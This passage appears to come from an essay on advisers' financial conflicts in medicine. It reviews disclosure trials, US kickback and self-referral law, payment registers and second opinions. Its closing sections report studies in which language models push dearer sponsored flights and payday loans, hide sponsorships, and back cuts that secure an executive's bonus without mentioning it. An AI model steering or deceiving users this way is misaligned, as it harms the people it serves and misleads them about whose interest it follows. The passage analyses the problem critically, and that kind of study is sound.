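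### Why patients in clinics react so little

In Rose and colleagues' trial, disclosure letters improved patients' knowledge but did not significantly change their trust in their doctor or the hospital. Patients who received a letter were also no more likely than others to miss or cancel an appointment. Explaining the risks or benefits of financial ties made no difference. Only 6% of the patients who remembered the letter said it had affected their opinion of their doctor.

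An earlier trial of mailed disclosures, published by Pearson and colleagues in 2006, also left trust unchanged overall. *‘You feel like you’ve been duped’* reports that patients felt more able to judge how a doctor's conflicts might affect their care. About a fifth of those who still remembered the letter three months later said it had increased their trust. Greater confidence could be dangerous if patients' judgement did not also improve, and the trial gives little reason to think it did.

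Participants in medical research seem equally unconcerned. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a 2006 survey by Hampson and colleagues in which more than 90% of patients in cancer trials expressed little or no worry about researchers' or hospitals' financial ties to drug companies.

These results do not contradict the burden of disclosure. The letters came from the hospital before the appointment, so patients did not have to respond to a doctor who had just admitted a conflict. The dice experiments suggest that disclosing this way is how to avoid adding pressure. In addition, Rose and colleagues measured trust and attendance, not whether patients accepted the drugs or devices their doctors recommended. Patients could have attended as usual and then questioned the advice or felt obliged to follow it, and the results would have been the same.

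The clinic results cast doubt on the idea that disclosure usually reduces trust, as it did in most of the experiments with strangers. Patients often already have a relationship with their doctor, and someone who is ill has good reason not to look for a new one. Patients also received less specific information. The dice players knew that the adviser would win a prize only if they chose die B, whereas the letter told patients that a doctor had received money from industry, without connecting it to any decision they faced. A patient might reasonably think that payments from a device company do not affect how her doctor treats her blood pressure.

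Patients could react more strongly to a letter disclosing that their surgeon owns a share in the centre where they are about to have an operation. For general notices about industry payments, though, the trials are better evidence than the experiments, and they suggest that the notices inform many patients but do little to protect them.

### When advisers can avoid the conflict

Disclosure may work better if it persuades advisers to give up the stake. In the dot-counting experiment described above, advisers could not choose how they were paid. Sah and Loewenstein then let advisers choose between $5 for an accurate estimate and $10 for one that was at least 100 dots too high. The share who chose the payment that rewarded bad advice was 63% when nobody would find out and 33% when they would have to disclose it.

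As a result, the people they advised made more accurate estimates. The share whose estimates were within ten dots of the truth rose from 14% to 35%. In another experiment, with university alumni, disclosure also reduced the share of advisers who accepted the conflict, from 39% to 16%. When disclosure was voluntary, about 24% accepted it. Every adviser who had refused the conflict chose to say so, and the people they advised trusted them more.

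Disclosure did not make advice less biased when advisers kept the conflict. In the alumni experiment, these advisers' suggestions were about 145 dots too high whether or not they had to disclose. Advice improved overall with disclosure because fewer advisers had a reason to mislead.

Public disclosure may have made some doctors or companies more careful about payments. Sah and Loewenstein note that drug marketing spending in the District of Columbia, including gifts to doctors, tended to fall between 2007 and 2010 under a mandatory disclosure law. A 2007 legal settlement had already forced makers of hip and knee implants to disclose their payments, and *Impact of US industry payment disclosure laws on payments to surgeons* used this to estimate the effect of the later national law. It associated the law with a lower median value of general payments to orthopaedic surgeons, but also a larger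 number of payments, mostly for food and drink. This is only partly reassuring, because doctors who accept even one cheap meal tend to prescribe more of the promoted drug.

Doctors also have less reason to give up a stake if patients do not react when they learn about it. Sah and Loewenstein argue that disclosure deters doctors more from accepting larger gifts, since a luxury holiday from a drug company would embarrass a doctor more than a free pen. But the patients studied by Rose and colleagues kept their appointments and their trust in doctors who had received more than $20,000. A doctor who expects that response might be willing to disclose a stake and keep it, unless colleagues or employers disapprove. Some doctors might give up a stake anyway, since many advisers who refused the conflict in Sah and Loewenstein's experiments gave ethical reasons.

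Doctors can refuse meals and consulting fees, and a surgeon can sell a share in a surgery centre. But a surgeon paid fee-for-service cannot avoid earning more when a patient agrees to an operation. A surgeon required to disclose that conflict is in the same position as the advisers in the first dot-counting experiment, who had to reveal their conflict but could not avoid it.

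## What protects patients where consent does not?

A patient who knows about her surgeon's financial stake still has to work out how it affected the advice. Other safeguards do not depend on her doing this. Lawmakers can forbid the stake, insurers can change how they pay, and someone with a different interest can make or check part of the decision. These measures have drawbacks, and some replace one biased party with another.

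### Forbidding the stake

Two US laws forbid certain financial ties in federal health programmes such as Medicare. One, the Anti-Kickback Statute, makes it a crime to knowingly pay or accept anything of value in return for referrals. *Fraud & Abuse Laws*, a guide for new doctors from the US health department's inspector general, lists free rent and excessive consulting fees as examples. Prosecutors must prove intent but not harm, so a doctor who takes money for ordering a wheelchair can be guilty even if the patient needed it. By contrast, the families in *D.A.B. v. Brown* lost because they could not show that kickbacks for growth hormone had injured their children.

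The Physician Self-Referral Law, known as the Stark law, bars doctors from referring Medicare or Medicaid patients for certain services to a provider with which they or an immediate relative have a financial relationship, unless an exception applies. The services include scans, laboratory tests, physical therapy and radiation therapy. Liability is strict, so the government does not have to prove intent, but an honest doctor can be penalised because a lease with the provider was badly drafted.

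Neither law would do much to protect the woman with the bad back. At sixty she is probably too young for Medicare, and neither law stops a surgeon from earning a fee for operating. The Anti-Kickback Statute also has a safe harbour for investments in surgery centres, which protects them from prosecution if they meet certain conditions.

The Stark law's exception for services in a doctor's own office permits much of what the law otherwise forbids. Regulations from CMS (2020), the agency that runs Medicare, set conditions on who performs the service, where they do it and who bills for it, but not on whether the patient needs it. A group practice can meet these conditions by having its own staff, under a doctor's supervision, scan patients in the same building as its office or in a central building it uses for such services.

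The main argument for the exception is that doctors can diagnose and start treatment in one visit. That argument fits some services better than others. According to the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging, Medicare data showed that plain X-rays were done on the same day as an office visit more than half the time, but MRI scans seldom were. A course of radiation for prostate cancer takes weeks.

*Addressing the growth of ancillary services in physicians' offices* (Winter, 2010), written for MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, set out ways to narrow the exception. Congress could remove radiation therapy and physical therapy from it, along with tests that doctors rarely provide on the day of a visit. It could also limit the exception to practices whose doctors do nearly all their work through the group, or Medicare could pay less for tests that doctors refer to themselves.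 Removing radiation therapy would affect cancer practices where different specialists work together, an arrangement that may benefit patients. But Winter noted that even well-integrated groups earn more when they provide more services. The exception was still in the regulations ten years later.

Professional bodies take predictable sides on the in-office ancillary services exception. The College of American Pathologists' *Self-referral and the In-Office Ancillary Services Exception* (2017) argues that the exception should not cover the laboratory examination of tissue. The college's members lose this work when other specialists open their own laboratories. The American Medical Association's *Medicare in-office ancillary services exception* defends the exception, citing a study the association commissioned of Medicare claims from 2008 to 2012. The study found that use of most of the disputed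 services in doctors' offices was growing more slowly or falling.

Total use can fall while doctors who own scanners still order more than they otherwise would, so that trend does not show that self-referral is harmless. The GAO found this kind of difference between new self-referrers and other providers. The association's stronger argument is that restrictions could send patients to hospitals, where the same service often costs more. The study of new surgery centre owners supports this, as it found savings when doctors moved patients out of hospitals.

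For MRI, CT and PET scans, the exception requires the doctor to tell the patient in writing, when referring her, that she can have the scan elsewhere. The doctor must also list at least five other suppliers within 25 miles, or all of them if there are fewer. The notice does not have to mention that the doctor profits from the scan. It may help a patient find a more convenient scanner, but it gives her no reason to ask whether she needs the scan.

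### Publishing payments

The Physician Payments Sunshine Act of 2010 created the public register of drug and device companies' payments to doctors. For 2026, CMS's *Data Collection* sets the reporting threshold at $13.82 for a single payment, or $138.13 for a year's total. The 2025 register holds 17.07 million records worth $14.67 billion. PALTmed's *CMS Publishes Program Year 2025 Open Payments Data* divides this total into $9.50 billion for research, $1.25 billion in ownership and investment interests, and $3.92 billion in other payments, including meals and speaking fees.

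In a survey reported in *Towards Patient-Centered Conflicts of Interest Policy*, 63.5% of American adults said it was at least somewhat important to know about the benefits doctors receive from companies when choosing a doctor. But hardly any patients know what their own doctor receives, so a register of these benefits has to work mainly by making doctors and companies more careful.

In *Assessing the impact of the Physician Payments Sunshine Act*, Cheng, Duan and Zhou (2024) compared Massachusetts and Minnesota, which already had disclosure laws, with neighbouring states that did not. After the national law took effect, four large drug companies bought meals for almost 900 fewer doctors a year in the average neighbouring state, relative to the change in the state with an earlier law. Travel payments did not clearly change. The comparison uses eight years of annual totals, and the early figures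 come from a different database. The government estimated that complying with the law would cost companies $180 million a year.

Guo, Sriram and Manchanda (2021), in *The Effect of Information Disclosure on Industry Payments to Physicians*, followed about 50,000 doctors and 16 brands of diabetes drug for 29 months. Publishing drug companies' payments to doctors online did not significantly change the average payment. Payments may even have risen for expensive drugs and for doctors who prescribed heavily. However, companies knew that publication was coming and could have cut back on lunches before anyone saw the data.

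The evidence on prescribing is also mixed. *Let the Sunshine In* (Guo, Sriram and Manchanda, 2020) compared doctors on either side of the Massachusetts border and found that the state's disclosure law reduced prescriptions for statins, antidepressants and antipsychotics. In a study by Chao and Larkin, described in UCLA Anderson Review, brand-name prescriptions fell after the same law without a matching rise in generics, but the heaviest prescribers did not seem to change. Massachusetts also restricted meals and gifts at that time, which may explain part of the effect.

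A later extension of the national register had almost no effect on prescribing. In 2021 the register began to cover nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who had been prescribing generics about 85% of the time. Nadeem, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sunshine Act expansion and the prescription of generic medications*, estimate that the extension raised their generic share by 0.23 percentage points relative to doctors, or about one prescription in 430. Registers therefore seem to discourage some small gifts, but there is little sign that they restrain the doctors whose prescriptions are worth most to companies. They are more useful to researchers, who have used them to link gifts as small as a single meal with prescribing.

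### Changing how doctors are paid

A payer can change what doctors profit from without removing their financial stake. Salaries and capitation remove the reward for each extra service, and studies suggest that both reduce some useful care as well as some unnecessary care. Under shared savings, a group of doctors or hospitals keeps part of the savings if its patients' care costs less than a target. These programmes usually also measure quality, because a group could otherwise profit by neglecting patients.

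MedPAC preferred this general approach to banning self-referral. AuntMinnie's *MedPAC* reports that the commission wanted to reward providers for holding down volume while improving care, but expected new payment systems to take several years. The success of these systems depends on measuring the right things, and a payer can count blood pressure checks more easily than it can find patients whose doctors never mentioned a useful operation.

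Another option is a single payment for a group of related services. If one fee covers a visit and any scan, the doctor earns nothing extra by ordering the scan. But Winter warned that defining and pricing such bundles takes a lot of work. A bundle also affects only decisions about the services it covers. A fixed price for a back operation gives the surgeon a reason to use fewer supplies and shorten the hospital stay, but the surgeon still earns that price only if the patient has the operation.

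### Separating the roles

A doctor who cannot sell a treatment has less reason to recommend it. In 2000, South Korea stopped most doctors from dispensing the drugs they prescribed. Park and colleagues (2005) found that the share of patients with viral illnesses who received antibiotics, which do not work against viruses, then fell from about 81% to 73%. The share hardly changed among patients with bacterial illnesses. The reform mainly reduced prescriptions that patients did not need, although most patients with viral illnesses still received antibiotics. Doctors went on strike over the reform, and the government raised their fees, which shifted some of the cost to patients and insurers.

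Taiwan introduced a similar policy in 1997 but let clinics employ their own pharmacists. Chou and colleagues (2003) found that prescribing and drug spending fell at clinics without an on-site pharmacist. Clinics that hired one could keep profiting from the drugs, so the separation was partly a formality.

Separating diagnosis from surgery is harder, because the surgeon's knowledge of the operation helps in deciding who should have it, and patients have to pay for and attend another appointment. It can still work where the decision is not urgent. A health insurer in Michigan began requiring patients with back pain to see a physiatrist, a rehabilitation specialist who does not operate, before a non-urgent visit to a surgeon. Fox and colleagues (2013) reported that the number of spinal operations fell by about a quarter. The study did not randomise patients, and fewer operations are not always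 better. But under the rule, each patient got advice from someone who would not earn the surgical fee, whether or not she had thought to ask for it. A physiatrist could also have told the woman with the bad back about an exercise programme before she saw a surgeon.

### A second opinion

A second opinion does not remove the first adviser's stake, but it adds someone who may disagree. *Conflicted advice and second opinions* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2015) tested how a second opinion affects the first adviser. It used the dot-counting task from the pair's earlier experiments, in which the first adviser knew the true number and gained if the other person's estimate was too high. A second adviser, who could see the whole grid but had not been told the number, earned money only if the estimate was accurate.

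First advisers who knew there would be a second adviser exaggerated by 173 dots on average, compared with 105 among those who advised alone or did not know about the second adviser. They also said they cared less about helping. The people they advised still benefited from hearing both advisers, as 48% came within ten dots of the true number, compared with 29% of those who heard only the conflicted adviser.

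In another experiment, people could buy the second opinion for $2. The first advisers exaggerated about as much as when the second opinion was free and certain, even though they did not know whether anyone would buy it. People who trusted their first adviser were less likely to buy, but their trust was unrelated to the quality of the advice, so people who had received bad advice were no more likely to check it.

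A third experiment varied the second adviser's knowledge and price. Expert advisers knew the true number of dots, while the others saw the grid for only ten seconds. The last column includes people who chose not to buy the second opinion.

| Second opinion on offer | First adviser's average exaggeration, in dots | People within ten dots of the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, 50 cents | 70 | 80% |
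| Expert, $3 | 115 | 46% |
| Poorly informed, 50 cents | 142 | 16% |
| Poorly informed, $3 | 157 | 9% |

First advisers were most careful when a cheap expert could easily expose them. The prospect of repeat business also reduced exaggeration in a fourth experiment. First advisers who knew about a second adviser exaggerated by an average of 70 dots when there was only one round and 31 when the same person might come back. Repeat business gives a family doctor who sees a patient for years more reason to be careful than a surgeon who expects to operate on her once.

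Sah and Loewenstein conclude that second opinions may do the most harm when they are available but nobody uses them. Their data support this only weakly. Of the people who declined to pay $2 for a second opinion, 20% estimated correctly, about the same as the 21.5% of people who had no second adviser to consult. But only 25 people declined, too few to tell whether the two groups differed.

If a second opinion is required, the patient does not have to be suspicious to get one. Sah and Loewenstein cite earlier studies in which second opinions reduced unnecessary surgery, including a study of a mandatory Medicaid programme. However, unlike the experts in the experiment, doctors cannot look up the right answer. A second surgeon may have the same training and faith in the operation as the first, and may hope to perform it. A second opinion is more useful if it comes from a doctor who will not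 treat the patient, whatever she decides.

### Review by the insurer

Many insurers review recommended care before they agree to pay for it, which is called prior authorization. An insurer can compare a surgeon with hundreds of others, which a patient cannot do. Winter suggested reviewing only self-referring doctors who ordered more scans than their peers, but warned that review costs Medicare and doctors money, that its rules might not be based on good evidence, and that no independent research had shown a lasting effect on spending.

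Insurers also have a financial stake, usually the opposite of the surgeon's, which makes their approval informative. A patient has better reason to accept an operation if the insurer who has to pay for it agrees with the surgeon that she should have it. She learns less from a refusal, because the insurer saves money by refusing. In 2022 the health department's inspector general reviewed a sample of refusals by private Medicare plans, which receive a fixed payment for each member, and found that 13% of the refused requests had met Medicare's own coverage rules.

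A patient who is refused a treatment at least knows that someone proposed it and someone else blocked it. She can appeal, and her doctor has a reason to help her. But a patient whose doctor earns a bonus for avoiding referrals may never learn that a specialist was an option.

### Licences, lawsuits and professional norms

Authorities can also punish doctors for how they earned the money. State boards can revoke a medical licence, and the HHS inspector general can exclude a doctor from federal programmes for providing unnecessary services. Under the False Claims Act, a private person who exposes fraudulent billing can receive part of the money the government recovers. The inspector general lists office staff, former business partners and competitors among the possible whistleblowers. They may notice that a surgeon recommends the same operation to almost everyone, whereas each patient sees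 only their own recommendation. But these sanctions are better suited to blatant cases than to a surgeon who slightly overrates an operation.

Malpractice law judges doctors by accepted practice, so it gives patients little protection against unnecessary care that most of the profession considers reasonable. Fear of lawsuits can also lead doctors to order extra tests. The threat of a lawsuit protects patients most when overtreatment or neglect causes an obvious injury.

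Professional norms can influence a doctor even when nobody is watching, and they may explain why fees had little effect on dialysis and cancer procedures in Clemens and Gottlieb's study. They give less guidance when the medical case for two options is close, because a doctor can then choose the more profitable one without feeling disloyal to the patient.

### Does mandatory disclosure displace better rules?

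Some critics think that requiring disclosure makes stronger safeguards less likely. In *Medicine, Money, and Morals* (1993), the legal scholar Marc Rodwin argued that disclosure leaves doctors' conflicts of interest in place for patients to cope with, even though patients consult doctors because they need to rely on someone else's judgment. He pointed out that the law restricts conflicts more strictly for other fiduciaries, such as those who manage people's money, and he favoured similar rules for doctors.

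Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider extended the criticism to disclosure of all kinds, including informed consent, in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011). Disclosure works only if lawmakers choose the right information, the discloser explains it, and the recipient reads it, understands it and uses it well. People also receive far more disclosures than they could read, so a notice that would be useful alone gets lost among the others. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that lawmakers keep adding disclosures because they seem cheap and provoke little opposition, which lets lawmakers appear to solve a problem without doing so.

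Some of the law on doctors' financial interests fits this account. The 2010 health reform required doctors to give patients a list of other scanner suppliers but left self-referral for scans legal. In Moore's case, the majority rejected a property claim partly because the doctor had a duty to disclose. The majority in *Neade v. Portes* gave a similar reason for rejecting a separate claim against the doctor, since Illinois patients could now ask their health plan about its incentives. But disclosure does not always displace stricter rules. Congress passed the Anti-Kickback Statute and the Stark law when informed consent was already well established, and Massachusetts combined disclosure with limits on gifts.

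Defenders of consent can reply that its critics expect too much of one safeguard. A patient can refuse an operation without proving that the surgeon is biased, a power that no ban on kickbacks gives her. Having to disclose a conflict of interest can also lead advisers to avoid it, as participants in the dot-counting experiments did. Disclosure also creates a record. Moore's lawyers could compare what Golde had told him with a patent application and a share agreement.

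These replies support the right to refuse more strongly than they support notices about money. Ben-Shahar and Schneider could accept that surgeons need permission to operate and still doubt that another form helps patients decide whether to give it. The record can also protect the surgeon instead of the patient. If the woman with the bad back later sues, her signature will help the surgeon show that she knew about the risk of nerve damage, but the form is unlikely to record how the surgeon described the chance that her back would get better without an operation.

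## Do AI systems steer users toward someone else's interest?

A doctor who has nothing to gain from a prescription can still give biased advice if a drug company has paid to influence the software the doctor uses. Practice Fusion made electronic health records software that showed doctors alerts about a patient's care. In January 2020 it admitted taking kickbacks from an opioid maker. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay Largest Criminal Fine in Vermont History*, Practice Fusion had asked for nearly $1 million to create a pain alert that would lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids. The money came from the drug company's marketing department, which also helped design the alert.

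Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million, including more than $26 million in criminal fines and forfeiture. The civil settlement also covered thirteen other sponsored alerts, about which the company made no admission. The government alleged that drug companies helped choose the medical guidelines behind the alerts and the criteria for showing them, and sometimes drafted the wording. Doctors wrote many prescriptions after seeing sponsored alerts between 2014 and 2019, but the government did not estimate how many they would have written without the alerts.

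If a patient had asked one of these doctors about financial ties, the doctor could have honestly said there were none. The duty to disclose in Moore's case covers the treating doctor's own interests, so it would not have helped the patient. Prosecutors instead used the Anti-Kickback Statute, which does not require proof that a patient was harmed. Under the settlement, an independent organisation must approve any sponsored alert before Practice Fusion can use it, so the check doesn't depend on the doctor or the patient suspecting anything.

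### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, for adults on its free plan and its low-cost Go plan. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by 21 October the ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that ad revenue had reached a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August. Spread over more than a billion weekly users, that is roughly a dollar per user per year. The amount of money at stake in any one conversation is therefore tiny, as it is when a drug company buys a doctor lunch.

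OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) states that the company labels ads as sponsored, shows them separately from answers and does not let them influence the answers. OpenAI matches ads to the conversation and to the user's past chats and responses to ads. Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026) describes how a language model interprets what the user wants over several messages, runs the auction among advertisers and places the winning ad.

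If the ads stay separate from the answers, they are more like a poster in a waiting room than a Practice Fusion alert. But users have to trust OpenAI on this, because an answer that slightly favored an advertiser's product would look much like one that didn't. OpenAI might also earn more when a conversation turns to things people can buy, whichever advertiser wins the auction. That would give the company a financial interest in the answers even if no advertiser influenced them.

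During the first test, OpenAI kept ads away from conversations about health, mental health and politics, and said it would expand as its safeguards matured. In October, *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) described guardrails that help keep ads out of sensitive conversations and those with emotionally vulnerable users. It also reported that WeightWatchers, one of the advertisers, was paying about 15% less to win a customer through ChatGPT than through paid search. Weight loss is both a health topic and something people shop for, so it is hard to say which conversations a rule about health should cover.

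OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of another format in September. Users who click on an ad can start a conversation with a "Sponsored Agent", an AI that a business pays for. These users know that the agent advising them is sponsored, but they still have to judge each piece of advice it gives.

### Models with a sponsor to please

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested what language models do when the company deploying them has a financial stake in the answer. They set up 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site. The system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users do not normally see, encouraged but did not require the model to favour certain airlines because the site earned a commission from them. A user then asked for help choosing between two flights, and the sponsored one cost almost twice as much. The researchers ran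 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user. They chose the sponsored airlines at random so that any bias a model had for or against a particular airline would not affect the results.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. In a second test, the user asked to book a flight with an airline that was not a sponsor. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative anyway, and GPT-5.1 did so in 88% of trials. The last column of the table shows how often the models failed to reveal the sponsorship.

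| Model | Recommended the dearer sponsored flight | Mentioned a sponsored alternative without revealing the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% |
| Qwen-3 Next | 70% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% |

Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the sponsored flight least often of these five models, and when it mentioned a sponsored alternative, it hardly ever described that flight more favourably than the one the user had asked for. But it was also the least likely to reveal the sponsorship, a fact that would have given users a reason to be careful.

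Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers. The models influenced users through what they selected and emphasised, as a surgeon can by describing an operation accurately without mentioning an exercise programme. Grok 4.1 Fast described the sponsored alternative more favourably in about 96% of the replies that mentioned it. The researchers chose the sponsors at random, so a neutral adviser would have favoured the sponsored flight at most half the time, and less often after taking the price into account. On average, models left out the price in about a fifth of the replies that mentioned the sponsored flight, though older models such as GPT-3.5 did so most often.

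On average, the models also recommended the more expensive flight to 64% of users whose messages suggested a privileged background and to 49% of those who seemed disadvantaged. Letting a model reason before answering widened this gap. Wealthy travellers get nothing for the extra money, though someone could defend the gap by arguing that overpaying hurts them less.

### Whether the size of the reward matters

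In a follow-up, Wu and colleagues told the models the site's commission and the user's wealth. They then estimated how each affected the recommendation with an equation of this form:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α − β × (extra cost ÷ user's wealth) + γ × commission in dollars

Here α is the model's basic tendency to favour the sponsor, β is the weight it gives to the cost to the user, and γ is the weight it gives to the site's earnings. Most models had a substantial basic tendency to favour the sponsor and gave some weight to the user's cost. They responded less consistently to the commission.

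Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated this test on GPT-3.5 and found the same contrast. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% of the fare changed the share of sponsored recommendations by only a few percentage points. Raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the share from 10–15% to around 90%.

In McGuire and Pauly's model, doctors respond to the profit margin on each service, so a payer can change their advice by changing the fee. A language model like GPT-3.5 seems to respond to being told that there is a sponsor, but hardly at all to how much the sponsor pays. Cutting commissions would then reduce the bias only if it led the company to rewrite the model's instructions.

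Rewriting the models' instructions does not always work either. When Wu and colleagues told the models to act only in the customer's interest, many recommended the sponsored flight less often. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more often in most conditions, sometimes in over 90% of trials. The researchers do not explain why. The instruction may have drawn more attention to the sponsor.

### Payday loans

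In the most worrying test, a user in serious financial trouble asked for advice. The system prompt told the model to promote payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high cost, when doing so was "necessary for the user's benefit". Nine of the ten models recommended the lenders in more than 60% of trials, while the tenth, Claude 4.5 Opus, did so in at most 1%.

The instruction, read literally, gave the models a good reason to refuse, since an expensive loan is seldom what a person in debt needs. Only one of the ten usually did. The models did better when a user brought a maths problem and the sponsors were study services. All of them tried to solve the problem every time instead of just sending the user to a sponsor, although most sometimes also promoted one.

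Wu and colleagues arguably measured mainly obedience, since they put the sponsor's interest into a prompt, and a model that follows reasonable instructions from the company deploying it is doing what its developers intended. Obedience is not the whole explanation, because the models differed from one another, and the effect on the user is much the same whether the bias comes from the model or from its instructions. But the objection limits what we can conclude about any particular product. The results show how models respond if a company gives them such instructions, whereas OpenAI says that advertising does not influence ChatGPT's answers.

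The experiments also used only prompts. A company could instead train a model to favour a sponsor, and Wu and colleagues did not test whether training would produce a bias that is stronger or harder to override.

Developers have since replaced the leading models in the study, so the exact percentages are out of date. Newer models are not necessarily better. In the Claude and Gemini families, the more capable models treated users much better than the less capable ones, and GPT models improved modestly. In the Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families, the larger models favoured the sponsor more.

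### The replication

Maier and colleagues ran the same experiments on ten models whose weights anyone can download, along with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The ten open models recommended the more expensive sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials, and the two OpenAI models did so in 53.0%. All ten open models favoured the sponsor more often when the user seemed well off.

They then tested four versions of a short request added to the user's message. The table shows how often the models still recommended the sponsored flight.

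| What the user added | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

Maier and colleagues emphasise the comparison table, but the request for a table also included a rule for choosing. Asking for the cheapest acceptable flight without a table worked almost as well on the open models, so the table itself may have contributed little. The user who asked for the cheapest flight had already decided what a good answer would be, and the model only had to look it up. The woman with the bad back could ask a chatbot to list her treatments in a neutral table, but she doesn't know what rule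 to give it for choosing among them, and she has no complete list to check the table against.

The models did worst on the payday loans, and no one tested these requests there either. The ten open models named a payday lender or a loan of that kind in 958 of 1,000 replies, and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200. These figures come from a keyword search, which would also count replies that warned the user against such loans. Maier and colleagues read 30 replies and put the overcount below 2%. Thirty replies are too few to establish a figure that low, but if such warnings had been common, some would probably have appeared among them.

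The replication also shows how much these percentages depend on the scoring method. Both teams used another language model to classify the replies. When Maier and colleagues gave the same 1,000 replies to three different classifiers, the rate of sponsored recommendations was 47%, 65% or 71%. With the request for a table, the rate stayed below 2% with all three, so the reduction is more certain than the rate without the request.

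Concealment is even harder to measure, and the classifiers often gave conflicting results. Maier and colleagues first accidentally gave the classifier the model's reasoning as well as its reply, and the concealment rate was only 3%. The reasoning mentioned the sponsors, but the reply often did not. When they gave the classifier only the reply, the rate for the open models was 72% among replies that raised a sponsored alternative.

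### Advice that is always too high by the same amount

A booking site's preference for certain airlines is hard to compare with a surgeon's preference for surgery. Hasani Balyani and colleagues used Crawford and Sobel's model of cheap talk, which represents an adviser's bias as a single number. They told eight language models the true value of a quantity between 0 and 1, and each model then wrote a message to a reader, who would choose a number. The payoff rule they gave the models rewarded them most if the reader's choice exceeded the true value by the amount of the bias, which ranged from 0 to 0.12.

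The models gave clear advice where a strategic adviser would have been vague. On a scale from 0 (the messages reveal nothing) to 1 (they reveal the true value completely), the models scored between 0.82 and 0.96 when they had a bias, while the most informative strategic advice would have scored between 0.18 and 0.53. The models' scores exclude Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format too often. It made little difference whether the instructions stressed honesty or told the model to maximise its own payoff.

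The number in a model's message was typically the true value plus the model's own bias. When the bias was 0.01, 99.5% of the numbers were within 0.002 of that sum.

Suppose the number is the severity of a patient's back problem. The true severity is 0.40 and the adviser's bias is 0.12, so the message is 0.52. A patient who knows the bias can subtract it to get the true severity. She does much better than she would with the strategic adviser, who would tell her only that the severity was above 0.26.

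A patient who trusts the message will act on 0.52, which is what the adviser's payoff rule rewards. She is unlikely to notice the error by comparing cases, because the adviser adds the same amount to every number, so a bad back still gets a higher number than a mild one. Knowing that the adviser is biased doesn't help her much unless she knows by how much. A report of 0.52 could mean 0.40 from an adviser with a bias of 0.12, or 0.51 from one with a bias of 0.01.

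The reader in the benchmark was a statistical program that learned the size of the bias from messages paired with the true values. A company that deploys an adviser could collect the same kind of record if it eventually learned the true values. Patients usually can't, because they may never learn whether they needed the treatment. Most real advice also comes in words, so a patient told that there is "a fairly strong case for surgery" has no number to correct for bias.

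The models' openness is not good evidence that they would stay open if openness lowered their payoffs. Because the program corrected for the bias, vague messages would have lowered the models' payoffs. With a bias of 0.12, the loss was about 0.014 for a model that revealed everything and would have been about 0.050 for one that used the strategic adviser's two intervals. Some of the models could have given the strategic answer. When the researchers told them how many intervals to use, Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct interval in 84% to 99% of its messages, and GPT-5.5 did so in 65% to 80%. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test a situation in which vagueness would raise a model's payoff.

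### Stakes without a sponsor

Models can also favour someone without being told to. *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) asked eight models whether a fictional company should cut spending on a research programme or a marketing campaign. The documents mentioned that the chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. In half the trials the company was on course to pass that target, and in the other half it was $30,000 short, so a cut could secure the bonus. Two sentences in the system prompt specified whether the model reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. All the models were instructed to be objective.

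When the bonus was at stake, models that reported to the chief executive recommended cutting an extra 8.1% of the budget, compared with an extra 4.3% for models that reported to the auditor. The comparison is needed because falling short of a target might be a reason to save money whoever is asking. The difference of 3.8 percentage points could be due to chance. A follow-up gave stronger evidence. It used four of the models, all reporting to the chief executive, and the increase was 12.2% when the bonus went to the chief executive and 4.2% when it went to another executive.

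The models often mentioned the bonus openly as a business reason for the cut, without calling it a conflict of interest. In one case that So and Imas reproduce, the model wrote in its reasoning that the bonus should not be the main reason for the decision, but its report to the chief executive recommended ending the programme without mentioning the bonus. So and Imas do not call this deliberate concealment, since a short report leaves out a lot.

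A general instruction to identify conflicts of interest had an uncertain effect. Telling the models that the bonus was a conflict and must not influence them reduced the increase from 9.7% to 1.9% across four models. That remedy requires someone to notice the conflict in advance and write it into the prompt, and in a hospital that person might be the manager whose bonus depends on the number of operations.

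Five of the eight models clearly showed the effect, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku and o4-mini did not. After pilot tests, So and Imas picked some models likely to show the effect and some likely not to, so five in eight is not an estimate of how common the problem is. They ran the main experiment in April 2026 on models that were already old. As in the flight experiments, the prompt described the relationship. The study covered only business decisions.

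An AI adviser may also favour its own work. The research group Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that recent models, given tasks from its own research, preferred their own output to better work by people. The models had no sponsor or supervisor to please. The tasks were not medical, but the finding is a reason for caution when a patient asks a chatbot to compare its earlier suggestion with her doctor's plan. Unlike surgeons who favour surgery, who see at least some of their patients afterwards, the chatbot may never learn what happened to her.

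## Can people protect themselves once they know what an AI adviser wants?

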